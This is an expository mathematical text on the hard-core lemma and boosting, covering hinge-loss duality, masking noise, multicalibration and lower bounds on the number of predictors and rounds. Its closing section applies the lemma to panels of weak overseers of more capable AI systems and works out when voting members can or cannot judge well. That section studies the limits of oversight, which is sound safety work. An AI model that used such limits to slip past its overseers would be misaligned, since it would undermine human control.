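Now choose a penalty rate ε. The theorem equates two quantities:

- the least value, over all weights, of the average hinge loss of F plus ε(|λ₁| + … + |λₘ|);
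- the greatest density of a measure M for which the average of M(x)f(x)hᵢ(x) lies between −ε and ε for every predictor hᵢ.

The averages are over all inputs, though any other fixed distribution would work. The penalty discourages huge weights on predictors that are barely correlated with f. The same ε is the amount of correlation allowed for the measure.

If a predictor has advantage γ on M, the average of M·f·h is 2γ times the density of M, so the condition limits the advantage to ε/(2 · density). At a density of 2%, for example, ε = 0.002 keeps every advantage to at most 5%. But a measure with density below ε meets the condition automatically, however well the predictors do on it, so the greatest density is evidence of hardness only if it is well above ε.

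### The easy inequality

It takes only a few lines to show that the loss is never smaller than the density. Take any combination F and any measure M that meets the condition. For every input x,

max(0, 1 − f(x)F(x)) ≥ M(x) · (1 − f(x)F(x)).

If 1 − f(x)F(x) is positive, multiplying it by a weight of at most 1 cannot increase it. If it is negative, the left side is 0 and the right side is at most 0. Averaging over all inputs and writing out F gives

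average hinge loss ≥ density of M − Σ λᵢ · (average of M·f·hᵢ).

Each average in the sum lies between −ε and ε, so the whole sum is at most ε Σ|λᵢ|. Moving it to the left gives

average hinge loss + ε Σ|λᵢ| ≥ density of M.

The density of any hard-core measure is thus at most the penalised loss of any combination. If a measure and a combination make the two equal, that measure has the maximum density and that combination has the minimum loss.

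In such a pair, M must be 1 wherever the margin is below 1 and 0 wherever it is above 1, because otherwise the first inequality in the derivation is not tight. Where the margin is exactly 1, the value of M does not affect whether that inequality is tight. Similarly, Impagliazzo's algorithm IHA gives an input full weight when incorrect votes outnumber correct ones, and no weight when correct votes lead by a large enough margin.

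### What convex duality adds

The easy inequality leaves room for a gap between the least loss and the greatest density. To see why there is none, note that the hinge loss at x is the largest value of w · (1 − f(x)F(x)) over all weights w between 0 and 1. The learner's problem is therefore a game. The learner chooses the λᵢ, an opponent who has seen them chooses M, and the learner pays

average of M·(1 − f·F) + ε Σ|λᵢ|.

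Suppose the opponent has to choose M first. If some predictor's correlation with f on M exceeds ε in absolute value, the learner can raise that predictor's weight without limit and drive the loss towards minus infinity. If there is no such predictor, the learner can do no better than to set every λᵢ to 0, which makes the loss equal to the density of M. The opponent's best choice is therefore the densest measure on which no predictor has such a correlation.

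The easy inequality shows that the opponent cannot gain by moving first, and convex duality shows that the opponent does not lose by it either. Nisan's proof of the hard-core lemma used the minimax theorem to swap the order of moves. Gopalan and colleagues use Fenchel's duality theorem, which implies the minimax theorem and also covers many other losses. Fenchel's theorem requires the loss to be convex in the weights, meaning that the loss of the average of two combinations is never more than the average of their losses. The hinge loss meets this requirement, but the error rate does not.

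### Two panels of three predictors

The equality also holds for ε = 0, when every predictor must be right on exactly half the weight of M. An example splits the inputs into three equal regions A, B and C, as in the earlier run of IHA. It has two panels of three predictors, and each predictor is wrong on one third of the inputs.

In the scattered panel, h₁ is wrong on A, h₂ on B and h₃ on C. If each predictor has weight 1, every input gets two right votes and one wrong one, so the margin is 1 everywhere and the loss is 0. Let a, b and c be the total weights that M gives to A, B and C. Since h₁ is right on exactly half the weight, a = b + c. Similarly, b = a + c and c = a + b. Adding the first two equations gives c = 0, and by symmetry a and b are also 0. Only the zero measure is hard for all three predictors, so the density is also 0.

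In the shared-error panel, all three predictors are wrong on A and right elsewhere. They are therefore the same function, and only their total weight λ matters. For λ between 0 and 1, the average hinge loss is

(1 + λ)/3 + 2(1 − λ)/3 = 1 − λ/3,

which falls to 2/3 at λ = 1. A larger λ only increases the loss on A, because the loss on B and C is already 0. A negative λ gives a loss above 1. The least loss is therefore 2/3.

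For the hard-core density, the weight on A must equal the combined weight on B and C. A contributes at most 1/3 to the density, so the density is at most 2/3. Weight 1 on A and 1/2 on each of B and C reaches this limit.

| | Scattered panel | Shared-error panel |
|---|---|---|
| Error of each predictor | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Least average hinge loss | 0 | 2/3 |
| Densest measure on A, B, C | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 |
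| Greatest density | 0 | 2/3 |

The predictors are equally accurate in both panels, so the whole difference comes from where their errors fall.

With ε = 0.01, the common value rises to 0.03 for the scattered panel and to about 0.677 for the shared-error panel. The 0.03 comes from giving every input a weight of 0.03, and each predictor is still right on two thirds of that measure, so the value is not a sign of hardness. In the shared-error panel, no predictor has an advantage above 0.74% on the densest measure.

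### Why the density is 2δ

Holenstein's density of 2δ, twice that in Impagliazzo's proof, settled a question Impagliazzo had asked, according to *Distribution-Specific Agnostic Boosting*. In the shared-error panel, the error is 1/3 and the density is 2/3. Half of that density comes from inputs the predictors get wrong, and half from inputs they get right. Without the correctly answered inputs, the negation of the predictor would always be right on the remaining inputs. The analysis of IHA counts only the errors, each of which has weight 1, so it guarantees a density of only δ.

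A measure can also be balanced but less dense than it needs to be. In 2009, Luca Trevisan, Madhur Tulsiani and Salil Vadhan proposed weighting each input by the distance between the true answer (0 or 1) and p(x), an estimate of the probability that the answer is 1. In the shared-error panel, if p gives the predictors' answer a probability of 2/3, the weights are 2/3 on A and 1/3 elsewhere, and the density is 4/9. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues divide these weights by the larger of p and 1 − p, here 2/3, which raises them to 1 on A and 1/2 elsewhere.

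The Simons Institute notes obtain the same weights from a booster that groups inputs by the answers of all the predictors collected so far. Within each group, inputs with the rarer value of f get weight 1 and the others get (1 − q)/q, where q is the share of the more common value. For example, if q = 2/3, inputs with the more common value get weight 1/2. The method reaches density 2δ, but the number of groups can double in every round, so the final predictor may be exponentially large.

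The equality gives a general reason for the factor of two. The simplest way to turn a score into an answer is to take its sign. Each mistake then has a margin of at most 0 and a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate is at most the average hinge loss. By this argument, a δ-hard function has an average hinge loss of at least δ, and the equality gives a measure of density δ.

A random threshold does better. Draw t uniformly between −1 and 1, and answer +1 if F(x) is above t and −1 otherwise. If the true answer is +1 and the score is 0.4, the answer is wrong when t is 0.4 or more, which has probability 0.3. That is half the hinge loss of 0.6. For any score, the probability of a mistake is at most half the hinge loss. Averaged over t, the error rate is therefore at most half the average hinge loss, and at least one fixed threshold does no worse than this average. The full density now follows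 in three steps:

1. Suppose that every combination, with any threshold, is wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs.
2. Then every combination has an average hinge loss of at least 2δ.
3. By the equality, there is a hard-core measure of density at least 2δ.

According to Gopalan and colleagues, Holenstein's factor of two is precisely this factor between error and hinge loss. They trace the threshold method to a 2008 paper on agnostic learning by Adam Kalai, Klivans, Yishay Mansour and Servedio, who used it to reach the optimal error instead of twice the optimum. (To apply the argument to circuits, the combination must also use few enough predictors to fit within size s.)

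### Hiding the target with noise

Like the label-changing boosters, Gopalan and colleagues use M to add noise to the labels instead of reweighting the inputs. With probability 1 − M(x), they replace the label of x with a coin toss. The noise is a masking channel if no predictor in the class can distinguish the resulting labels from pure coin tosses. Most of the noise goes to the easy inputs, since the labels of the hard ones already look random.

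In the shared-error panel, the labels on A stay as they are, and each label on B and C flips with probability 1/4. The predictors are then wrong on all of A and right on three quarters of B and C, so they are right on exactly half of all inputs. This flips only 1/6 of all labels. In the scattered panel, every label has to flip with probability 1/2, so half of them flip.

The amount of noise needed to mask a function gives a lower bound on every predictor's error. On the noisy labels of the shared-error panel, every predictor is wrong half the time. Restoring the true labels changes only 1/6 of them, so no predictor's error can fall below 1/2 − 1/6 = 1/3. In general, if masking noise flips at most a fraction 1/2 − δ of the labels, every predictor in the class is wrong on at least a fraction δ of inputs, so functions that can be masked with less noise are harder to predict.

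Other losses have their own versions of the equality, with different limits on M:

| Loss at x | Allowed values of M | Quantity to maximise | Shared-error panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge loss | 0 to 1 | average of M | 2/3 |
| Absolute error, \|f − F\| | −1 to 1 | average of M | 2/3 |
| Half the squared error, (f − F)²/2 | any number | average of M − M²/2 | 4/9 |

A negative M(x) means the noise flips the label more than half the time. For the squared error, M can exceed 1, so it no longer describes noise. In the shared-error panel, M is 4/3 on A and 2/3 elsewhere, again a ratio of two to one.

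### More than two labels

Suppose there are three possible labels, and on every input the predictors can rule out one of them but cannot tell which of the other two is right. They are wrong half the time, so the function is very hard. Yet no measure on the inputs makes the labels look uniformly random, because the true label is never the one ruled out, while a uniformly random label would be ruled out a third of the time.

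Noise can still hide the function if it changes each label to the ruled-out one with probability 1/3. All three labels are then equally likely, and two thirds of the original labels are unchanged. Another sign of hardness is how many labels can change without any predictor detecting it. In this example, swapping the two remaining candidates on every input changes every label, and no predictor can detect the swap.

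With two labels, these certificates of hardness are all versions of one hard-core measure. With more, Gopalan and colleagues show that each corresponds to a different extension of the hinge loss. Ignoring ε, a δ-hard function is guaranteed at least the following:

| Certificate | 2 labels | k ≥ 3 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Density of a measure on which labels look uniform | 2δ | no guarantee |
| Share of labels that survive masking noise | 1/2 + δ | 4δ/k |
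| Share of labels that can change unnoticed | 2δ | kδ/(k − 1) |

The example attains the bound on surviving labels, since 4δ/k is 2/3 for δ = 1/2 and k = 3. This bound is of little use for small δ, because replacing every label with a uniformly random one leaves a fraction 1/k unchanged by chance, which is more than 4δ/k whenever δ is below 1/4. The bound on unnoticed changes weakens gradually as the number of labels grows, from 2δ with two labels to 1.5δ with three and about 1.11δ with ten.

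The constants come from comparing each loss with the error rate when the label probabilities are known. If three labels have probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0, the lowest possible error rate is 1/2, but the loss that corresponds to uniform-looking measures can be 0, so a high error rate implies nothing about that loss.

### One certificate for many losses

The best measure or noise usually depends on the loss, but a multicalibrated predictor can provide certificates for many losses at once. It estimates the probability of each label on every input. Among inputs that receive the same estimate, no function in the class can distinguish the true labels from labels drawn at random with the estimated probabilities.

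Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2023), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, used such predictors to find hard-core sets for any yes/no function f, hard or not. They divide the inputs into pieces according to the estimate, so that f looks like tosses of one biased coin within each piece. If the rarer answer makes up a fraction b of a large enough piece, a hard-core set fills a fraction 2b of that piece.

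For example, suppose three pieces cover 50%, 30% and 20% of the inputs, and the rarer answer makes up 0%, 1% and 20% of them. The hard-core sets fill 0%, 2% and 40% of their pieces, or 8.6% of all inputs. A circuit that gives the more common answer in each piece is wrong on 4.3% of inputs, exactly half the combined density of the hard-core sets. If f is δ-hard for circuits large enough to do this, that density is therefore at least 2δ. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues later fixed a gap in the step that joins the pieces, which is straightforward for sets but takes more care for measures.

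They also showed how much calibration matters. A multiaccurate estimate has the right correlation with every function in the class, but it may still be uninformative. Suppose that h agrees with f on 75% of inputs, and that a 0/1-valued estimate p also agrees with h on 75%. Then p has the right correlation with h, yet p and f may agree on only half of the inputs. Calibration rules this out because it requires f to be 1 on nearly all inputs where p is 1.

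Gopalan and colleagues extend the method to k labels and large families of losses. They build one estimate using on the order of log(k)/ε² functions in the class. For each loss in the family, the estimate yields a prediction rule and masking noise. The noise serves as proof that no function in the class has a much lower loss than the rule.

This works because the best noise for inputs with the same estimate depends only on the estimated probabilities. If these are 50%, 30%, 15% and 5% for four labels, the noise has to bring each to 25%. It changes the fewest labels by moving 25 percentage points from the most likely label and 5 from the second most likely to the two least likely, which leaves 70% of labels unchanged. The same rule is optimal for every measure of fidelity that depends only on the probability that a label stays unchanged and increases with it. The full proof requires only weighted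 forms of calibration and multiaccuracy, which are easier to achieve than multicalibration.

Parikshit Gopalan, Adam Kalai and three others introduced omnipredictors, which are single predictors for many losses, in 2022. In *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, Hu and Vadhan (2025) proved a counterpart for hardness, which inspired the result on masking noise. They showed that one estimate can certify high pseudoentropy for many definitions of entropy at once. Pseudoentropy measures how random the labels appear to predictors of limited power. One can show that it is high by randomising the labels on the hard inputs instead of the easy ones. In the shared-error panel, replacing all labels on A and half of those on B and C with coin tosses leaves every predictor right on two thirds of the inputs, as before. Two thirds of the labels are now random, but the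 predictors cannot detect the change.

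## How many weak predictors any combination needs

A booster that has to work for every class of functions needs on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² weak predictors, and black-box proofs of the hard-core lemma lose at least the same factor in circuit size. When δ = 1% and γ = 5%, even the best boosters give a lemma that covers only circuits about 1,840 times smaller than those in its assumption, ignoring constants. Any proof of the lemma, black-box or not, loses at least a factor of order 1/γ².

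### Predictors with independent errors

Freund's *Boosting a Weak Learning Algorithm by Majority* (1990) showed that boost-by-majority combines the fewest predictors possible. Prairie and Tan state the lower bound that, for every booster, there is a class of functions and a weak learner with advantage γ that the booster must call at least on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² times.

The hard class contains one function f for each input length, chosen completely at random. The class is hard because a weak learner can make each new predictor by tossing a biased coin for every input. The predictor is right on that input with probability 1/2 + γ, independently of all other inputs and all earlier predictors. This learner ignores the booster's distribution, yet it almost always has the required advantage if the distribution is smooth. On a set containing 1% of all 40-bit inputs, chance typically changes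 the advantage by about 0.0005 percentage points, so a slightly larger bias makes up for it.

Reweighting gains nothing against such a learner. Apart from the few inputs for which the booster has labelled examples, its only evidence about f(x) is the set of coin tosses for x, because the values of a random function on other inputs reveal nothing about f(x). The best way to combine the tosses is a majority vote. The normal approximation to the binomial distribution gives the number of votes needed:

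| Target error δ | Advantage γ | Independent predictors needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 540 |
| 0.01% | 5% | 1,370 |
| 1% | 1% | 13,500 |

The boosters' formula ln(1/δ)/γ² gives about three times these numbers, so better reweighting could save only a constant factor in this case.

Lyu, Wu and Yang (2024) explain in *The Cost of Parallelizing Boosting* that each toss reveals only on the order of γ² bits of information about the correct label. For γ = 5%, this is about 0.007 bits, so one full bit takes at least 138 tosses.

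### Classes that need fewer predictors

Freund's bound applies to boosters that must work for every class. Prairie and Tan call the hard class highly artificial, and a learner designed for it could store f. Fewer calls can be enough if the class or the weak predictors have more structure.

*Boosting Simple Learners* (2020), by Alon, Gonen, Hazan and Moran, assumes that the weak predictors come from a class of bounded VC dimension. Up to logarithmic factors, on the order of 1/γ predictors are then enough if the booster combines them with a rule more complex than a majority vote. For γ = 5%, 1/γ is 20, while 1/γ² is 400. The assumption excludes the coin-tossing learner, whose independent errors require an increasingly complex class as γ shrinks. According to Prairie and Tan, the running time of this booster is exponential in 1/γ.

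Prairie and Tan's method is efficient and makes only on the order of log(1/δ) calls, even for an arbitrary initial distribution. It requires the class to contain the XOR of about log(1/γ) copies of each of its functions, and Freund's class does not contain these XORs. The method first uses a call on such an XOR to get a predictor that is correct 99% of the time. An ordinary booster then uses this procedure as its weak learner, as in Freund's two-level algorithm, and needs few rounds.

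The factor 1/γ² also appears in the number of examples, because the method needs log(1/δ)/γ² additional labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors, to select the right candidates from its decoder's lists. Prairie and Tan point out that the total number of examples is still comparable to or lower than that of existing boosters, which seem to need at least one new example per call.

### Two models of a black-box proof

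Freund's theorem covers only boosters, so another proof of the hard-core lemma might lose less circuit size. Lu and colleagues examined this possibility by defining two kinds of proof. Both start from a family of k predictors and a function f that has no hard-core set for that family, and must produce a function that agrees with f on at least 1 − δ of all inputs.

A strongly black-box proof has a fixed rule for combining the answers of q predictors. For each f, it selects q predictors from the family, runs them on the input x, and applies the rule to their answers. The rule can be any function of q bits. All the proofs of the lemma known in 2011 had this form, usually with a majority vote as the rule.

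A weakly black-box proof can use the predictors in any way, including running them on inputs other than x. It may also receive an arbitrary string of advice about f, whereas a strongly black-box proof receives only the list of selected predictors.

In a strongly black-box proof, s′ can be at most s/q, so q determines the loss of circuit size. Lu and colleagues proved that q must be at least on the order of log(1/δ)/γ², and the best boosters achieve this bound up to a constant factor.

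### The noisy-copies argument

They again choose f at random, then create k noisy copies of it. On each input, each copy agrees with f with probability 1/2 + 2γ, independently of the other copies. The bound follows from two facts about these copies.

First, if k is large enough, f almost certainly has no hard-core set. Take any set H of N inputs. A given copy has an expected advantage of 2γ on H, and the probability that its advantage is only γ or less is at most e^(−2γ²N). The probability that all k copies do this badly is at most e^(−2γ²Nk). There are at most (e/δ)^N sets of density δ, so by a union bound, the probability that any of them is hard-core is at most

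e^(N(1 + ln(1/δ) − 2γ²k)).

For δ = 1% and γ = 5%, the exponent is negative once k exceeds 1,121. With 1,200 copies and 40-bit inputs, a hard-core set is practically impossible.

Second, a small selection of copies cannot compute f accurately. At each input, each of the q selected copies is independently right 60% of the time in this example. No rule for combining them does better than a majority vote, which needs about 130 copies to bring the error down to 1%. With noticeably fewer, the expected error is above 1% at every input, and since errors at different inputs are independent, the overall error is almost certainly above 1% too. There are so many inputs that this holds for every selection at once.

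The proof uses an advantage of 2γ instead of γ so that each dense set has some copy with advantage γ. This lowers the number of predictors needed by a factor of about four, from 540 to 130, but does not change its order of growth. The argument resembles Freund's, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, but it extends the bound from boosters to any method of choosing the predictors, including one that knows f completely.

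### How much advice a proof needs

Weakly black-box proofs need an advice string of length at least on the order of (1/γ)·log k. The proof of this bound uses majority votes over small sets of predictors.

Let f be the majority vote of nine predictors from the family. For any set of inputs, we can draw a table with a row for each input and a column for each predictor, and mark the entries where the predictor agrees with the vote. Each row has at least five marks, so marks fill at least 5/9, or 55.6%, of the table. At least one column must reach this average, so one of the nine predictors has an advantage of at least 5.6% on the set. Therefore f has no hard-core set for γ = 5%. The same argument applies to majority votes of up to about 1/(2γ) predictors.

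Suppose the k predictors are random functions. Two panels that share fewer than half their members usually give votes that differ on a substantial fraction of inputs. Since there are about k^(1/(2γ)) panels, Lu and colleagues could find k^Ω(1/γ) whose votes all differ this much from one another. Each advice string produces one final function, which can be close to only one of these votes, so the advice must be long enough to identify the right panel.

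In the running example, the circuits have 540,000 gates and log k is about 22 million bits, so naming nine circuits takes about 190 million bits. The lower bound is of this order, while listing the 1,840 circuits that a booster combines takes about 40 billion bits. Lu and colleagues suspected that existing proofs could use less advice, but did not close the gap.

Because of this bound, the lemma has been difficult to use when f is known to be hard only for algorithms without advice. Luca Trevisan used the lemma to amplify the hardness of problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The available techniques could remove only on the order of log n bits of advice, so his result was limited to advantages that shrink more slowly than 1/log n.

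The uniform hard-core lemma of Barak, Hardt and Kale needs no such advice, but it does not contradict the bound. In each round, its weak learner selects one of k predictors, and this choice can convey log k bits about f. Over all rounds, these bits are more than enough to replace the advice string. A weakly black-box proof has only the family of predictors, without information about which of them would be useful. Lu and colleagues say the uniform lemma is more naturally seen as a boosting algorithm.

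Any weakly black-box proof of the hard-core lemma must be able to approximate the majority of about 1/(2γ) bits. Constant-depth circuits with gates that test whether a sum is divisible by a fixed prime cannot do this when γ is about 1/n, so black-box methods cannot prove the lemma for that class of circuits at that γ.

### Adaptive queries and larger alphabets

A strongly black-box proof chooses its q predictors in advance. A procedure that can use earlier answers to decide what to ask next sometimes does much better. Suppose a string consists of a 20-bit address and a table of about a million bits, all random except that the bit at the given address is always 0. A procedure that reads the address and then looks up that bit can distinguish this string from a fully random one in 21 queries, with a good chance of success, but a procedure that must fix its 21 positions in advance cannot.

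Grinberg, Shaltiel and Viola (2018), in *Indistinguishability by adaptive procedures with advice*, proved that adaptivity does not help with hardness amplification. If a black-box method turns a δ-hard function into one on which small circuits have advantage at most γ, its proof must convert a weak predictor for the new function into an accurate one for the original. This takes on the order of log(1/δ)/γ² queries, even if they are adaptive. To rule out tricks like the address lookup, they showed that fixing a limited number of bits makes the remaining ones look independent to any procedure with few queries. The hard-core lemma is one way to amplify hardness, so the bound also applies to black-box proofs of the lemma that yield amplification of this kind.

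In 2026, Shimizu and Yasunaga, in *Hardness Amplification Beyond Boolean Functions*, extended the bound to functions whose values are the integers modulo a prime p. Random guessing is then right with probability 1/p. If the weak predictor is right with probability (1 + ε)/p, the conversion needs at least on the order of

p · log(1/δ)/ε²

queries, again even if they are adaptive. For p = 2, this is the earlier bound with γ = ε/2.

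The factor p reflects how the absolute advantage over guessing shrinks as p grows. With ε = 0.1, a predictor for two values is right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For p = 101, it is right only 1.09% of the time, compared with 0.99% for guessing, and the bound is about 50 times higher. Shimizu and Yasunaga also proved a version of the XOR lemma for sums modulo p, in which the loss of circuit size grows polynomially with p. Their lower bound shows that no black-box proof could reduce this to logarithmic growth. That bound concerns hardness amplification and does not directly establish how large a hard-core set a function with p values must have.

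### A function with no better hard-core set

These bounds on proofs leave open whether the lemma itself could be improved. Perhaps every function that is 1%-hard for circuits of a billion gates has a hard-core set for circuits of half a billion, and only an unfamiliar kind of proof could show it. Trevisan raised this question. Lu and colleagues thought an answer would require lower bounds on circuit size far beyond reach.

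Blanc and colleagues found a way around this obstacle in 2024. For every γ and all sufficiently large s, they proved that there is a function f such that:

- every circuit of size s is wrong on at least 1% of all inputs;
- on every set of constant density, some circuit of size O(γ²s) has advantage γ.

The second property means that no set of constant density is hard-core for circuits much larger than γ²s. The obstacle Lu and colleagues had in mind concerns explicitly described functions, but Blanc and colleagues only needed to show that a suitable f exists, which they could do by counting.

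They start with a simpler setting, in which a predictor's complexity is the number of input bits it reads. The hard-core lemma also holds in this setting, with the same loss of order γ². Let f be the majority of k bits, each written as +1 or −1.

A predictor that reads only half the bits is wrong about a quarter of the time. Let Y be the sum of the bits it reads and Z the sum of the others. Its best prediction is the sign of Y, which is wrong if Z has the opposite sign and a larger absolute value. Y and Z have the same distribution, so, ignoring ties, Z has the larger absolute value half the time, and the signs differ in half of those cases. The predictor's accuracy is therefore below 80% for every large enough k.

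On every dense set H, however, a single bit has a useful advantage. Multiplying the sum of the bits by their majority gives the absolute value of the sum, so

average over i and over H of xᵢ · f(x) = (1/k) · average over H of |x₁ + … + xₖ|.

The bits would be useless on H only if H consisted almost entirely of near ties. But each value of the sum occurs on at most a fraction of order 1/√k of all inputs, so there are too few near ties to fill a dense set. If H has density c, the absolute value of the sum is usually at least of order c√k. The right side is then of order c/√k, and at least one bit must do at least as well as the average.

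For k = 101, the figures are as follows:

| Predictor | Inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One bit | all | 54.0% |
| Best single bit | hardest set of density 1/2 | 51.6% |
| Majority of 50 bits | all | about 75% |
| Majority of 100 bits | all | 96.0% |

The hardest set contains the closest votes, with an average margin of 3.3. Even on this set, each bit predicts the result correctly slightly more than half the time. But a predictor that ignores just one of the 101 bits is wrong on 4% of all inputs.

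If γ is about 1/√k, then γ²k is about 1. The majority function is mildly hard for predictors that read k/2 bits, but no set of constant density is hard-core for predictors that read only one bit.

### From bits to gates

The majority function does not by itself settle the question for circuits, because a small circuit can count 101 bits. Blanc and colleagues make each bit expensive to compute. They divide the input into k blocks of b bits, choose a different function fᵢ for each block, and define

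F(X₁, …, Xₖ) = majority of f₁(X₁), …, fₖ(Xₖ).

Each fᵢ takes the values +1 and −1 equally often but is otherwise arbitrary. A circuit with on the order of 2ᵇ/b gates can compute any one of them. On every dense set of inputs to F, the k values f₁(X₁), …, fₖ(Xₖ) also follow a dense distribution, so one of them has an advantage of order 1/√k, and a circuit for that single block is enough to achieve it.

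Reaching 99% accuracy takes on the order of k times as many gates as one block does, for some choice of the functions fᵢ. With b = 20 and k = 101, the formula 2ᵇ/b gives about 52,000 gates for one block, or about 5.3 million for all 101.

The proof has to exclude a less obvious strategy, in which a circuit uses few gates to approximate all of the fᵢ instead of computing half of them exactly. If the circuit attains correlation αᵢ with each fᵢ, Blanc and colleagues count this as computing α₁² + … + αₖ² of them exactly. They prove that, up to constant factors, the partial correlation is no more useful than computing that many exactly. So any one circuit is close to only about a 2^(−k·2ᵇ) fraction of the possible functions F, ignoring the constant in the exponent. There are too few circuits of size s to cover every F unless s is at least of order k·2ᵇ/b.

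The blocks need different functions for this to work. If every block used the same f₁, then by a theorem of Uhlig, a circuit could compute all k values using on the order of 2ᵇ/b gates, no more than for a single block.

### A shorter proof

In 2025, Kumar showed that a random function of the first few input bits, with no majority, also has this property. Suppose f is a random function of the first k bits, where 2ᵏ is of order s·log s. There are too few circuits of size s to approximate most such functions well, so some f is mildly hard.

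A small circuit can gain an advantage by dividing the 2ᵏ possible values into cells of 100 and storing only the more common answer for each cell, which makes its table a hundredth as long as the full one. For a random function, that answer is right for about 54 of the 100 values in a typical cell. In general, cells of size about 1/γ² give an advantage of order γ with about γ²·2ᵏ stored answers.

This simple version works on the uniform distribution, but the proof needs a circuit for every distribution, including one designed to make the two answers equally likely in each cell. Kumar first flips the values of f according to a pseudorandom pattern that a small circuit can compute. A suitable pattern makes enough cells unbalanced, and the circuit undoes the flips in its stored answers at the end. Andreev, Clementi and Rolim used this idea in 1997 for the uniform distribution.

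Kumar's theorem allows γ to be exponentially small in n, whereas the theorem of Blanc and colleagues does not apply when γ is 1/√n. Kumar's theorem also gives advantage γ on all distributions, however concentrated. It requires s to exceed 1/γ² by a factor of an arbitrarily small power of 1/γ.

Neither theorem shows that the factor log(1/δ) is necessary. For δ = 1%, γ = 5% and s = 10⁹, the best proofs give 543,000 gates, while the theorems only rule out sizes much above γ²s, or 2.5 million. Kumar conjectures that 543,000 is correct up to constants. Lu and colleagues' bound implies that at least strongly black-box proofs cannot improve on it.

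### The cost in examples

Blanc and colleagues used the same majority construction to find out how many labelled examples smooth boosting needs. If a weak learner needs m examples to reach advantage γ on any smooth distribution, existing smooth boosters reach 99% accuracy on the uniform distribution using on the order of m/γ² examples. For some classes, no learner can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing time.

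The hard class consists of the functions F with k of order 1/γ², again up to logarithmic factors. A strong learner must learn a constant fraction of the k·2ᵇ values in the tables of the fᵢ. Each label provides at most one bit, so the learner needs on the order of k·2ᵇ examples.

A weak learner needs only about 2ᵇ labeled examples. Whenever it sees an input with label y, it records y as its guess for the value of every block. The label agrees with each block's value slightly more often than not, so the recorded tables are slightly better than chance. To predict the label of a new input, the learner adds up its guesses for that input's blocks and compares the total with a random threshold. A plain majority vote could fail on some smooth distributions, because the guesses might be right in every block for a third of the inputs but in just under half the blocks for the rest.

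Suppose a weak learner uses m examples to achieve advantage γ on every distribution, however concentrated. Then on the order of m/γ examples are enough to learn the class to 99% accuracy. To see why, take the uniform distribution over d inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of answers. A learner that has seen m of these inputs can only guess on the others, so its advantage on a random pattern is at most m/(2d) on average. An advantage of γ therefore requires d ≤ m/(2γ). The VC dimension of the class is the largest such d, and on the order of that many examples are enough to learn the class. The argument does not work for a smooth weak learner, whose guarantee does not cover a distribution on only d inputs.

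For γ = 5%, boosting multiplies the number of examples by about 400 when the weak learner works only on smooth distributions, and by about 20 when it works on every distribution. However, the method that achieves the factor of 20 may be impractically slow. Efficient boosters still need a factor of 1/γ² in both cases, and Blanc and colleagues leave open whether this can be improved in the second case.

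### Training predictors in parallel

The circuit size in the hard-core lemma depends on the total number of predictors, but a learner's running time also depends on how many it must train one after another. AdaBoost needs the current predictor before it can choose the next distribution. With many computers, one might hope to train several predictors at once and finish in fewer rounds.

Long and Servedio (2011), in *Algorithms and hardness results for parallel large margin learning*, gave the first evidence against this by showing that a booster needs on the order of 1/γ² successive rounds, however many calls it makes in each. As Lyu and colleagues explain, the result covers only boosters that set an input's weight according to how earlier predictors classified it. With fewer rounds, such boosters can fail even when the weak learner ignores the distribution. The result does not cover boosters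 that draw random subsets of the data, which can be parallelized to some extent, but only with a very large increase in computation.

Without the restriction, the work required depends on the VC dimension d of the class the weak predictors come from. Karbasi and Larsen, in *The Impossibility of Parallelizing Boosting* (2023), proved that using fewer than about ln(m)/γ rounds requires exponentially many calls to the weak learner, where m is now the size of the training set. In their proof, the weak learner answers correctly outside a hidden set of inputs and randomly inside it, and the hidden set shrinks by a fraction 2γ in every round. After about 1/γ rounds, most of the answers are known, so the argument cannot prove a lower bound of about 1/γ² rounds.

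Lyu and colleagues closed this gap using the biased coins. In each round, one coin-tossing predictor can answer all the parallel calls that use spread-out distributions, so the booster learns nothing new from extra calls. A few random predictors answer the calls that use concentrated distributions. Any booster must therefore use on the order of 1/γ² rounds or make a number of calls exponential in d.

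They also gave an algorithm that uses the exception. In each round, it draws many random subsets of the training data from the current distribution and trains a weak predictor on each in parallel. It then takes R ordinary boosting steps, choosing from these predictors. A step succeeds if at least one of the subsets represents the new distribution well enough. This becomes less likely as the steps move the distribution further from the one the subsets were drawn from, so the algorithm needs more subsets.

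*Optimal Parallelization of Boosting* (da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Larsen, 2024) gives an improved version that reduces the number of rounds by a factor of R with about e^(dR) calls per round, ignoring constants in the exponent. For d = 10, halving the number of rounds takes about 485 million calls per round, and cutting it to a fifth takes about 5 × 10²¹. The paper also proves a nearly matching lower bound. For any booster with good accuracy, the number of rounds times the logarithm of the calls per round must be at least on the order of d·ln(m)/γ², outside some extreme ranges.

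## What the equivalence implies for panels of weak overseers

Many plans for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors rely on several weak overseers, which may be people, AI models or both. Each overseer judges the system's outputs only moderately well, and the hope is that together they judge them very well. In its research agenda *Computational Complexity Theory*, the UK AI Security Institute asks when supervision by weaker systems is provably impossible and how to bound its error. The hard-core lemma gives a partial answer for overseers who vote.

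### From predictors to overseers

| In the theorem | In oversight |
|---|---|
| Input x | An item to judge, such as an answer or a piece of code |
| Target function f | The correct verdict, to accept or reject |
| Predictor | An overseer |
| Class of predictors | The panel |
| Distribution of inputs | The mix of items that reaches the panel |

The predictors need not be circuits. Gopalan and colleagues state the lemma for any class of yes/no functions and any fixed distribution, so the class can be a panel of nine reviewers. Take 10,000 equally likely items, with δ = 1% and γ = 5%. At least one of the following is then true:

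- Some weighted vote of the members, with a suitable threshold, is right on at least 9,900 items.
- Some reweighting with a total weight of at least 200 items leaves every member right at most 55% of the time.

Both can be true at once, because the second case limits the accuracy of each member but not of the majority vote. A panel of 100 whose members are each right on 55% of the reweighted items could still get every one of these items right by a vote of 55 to 45. A panel of nine with the same individual accuracy could not, because a majority requires at least five of nine votes, or 55.6%, as in the earlier example of nine predictors.

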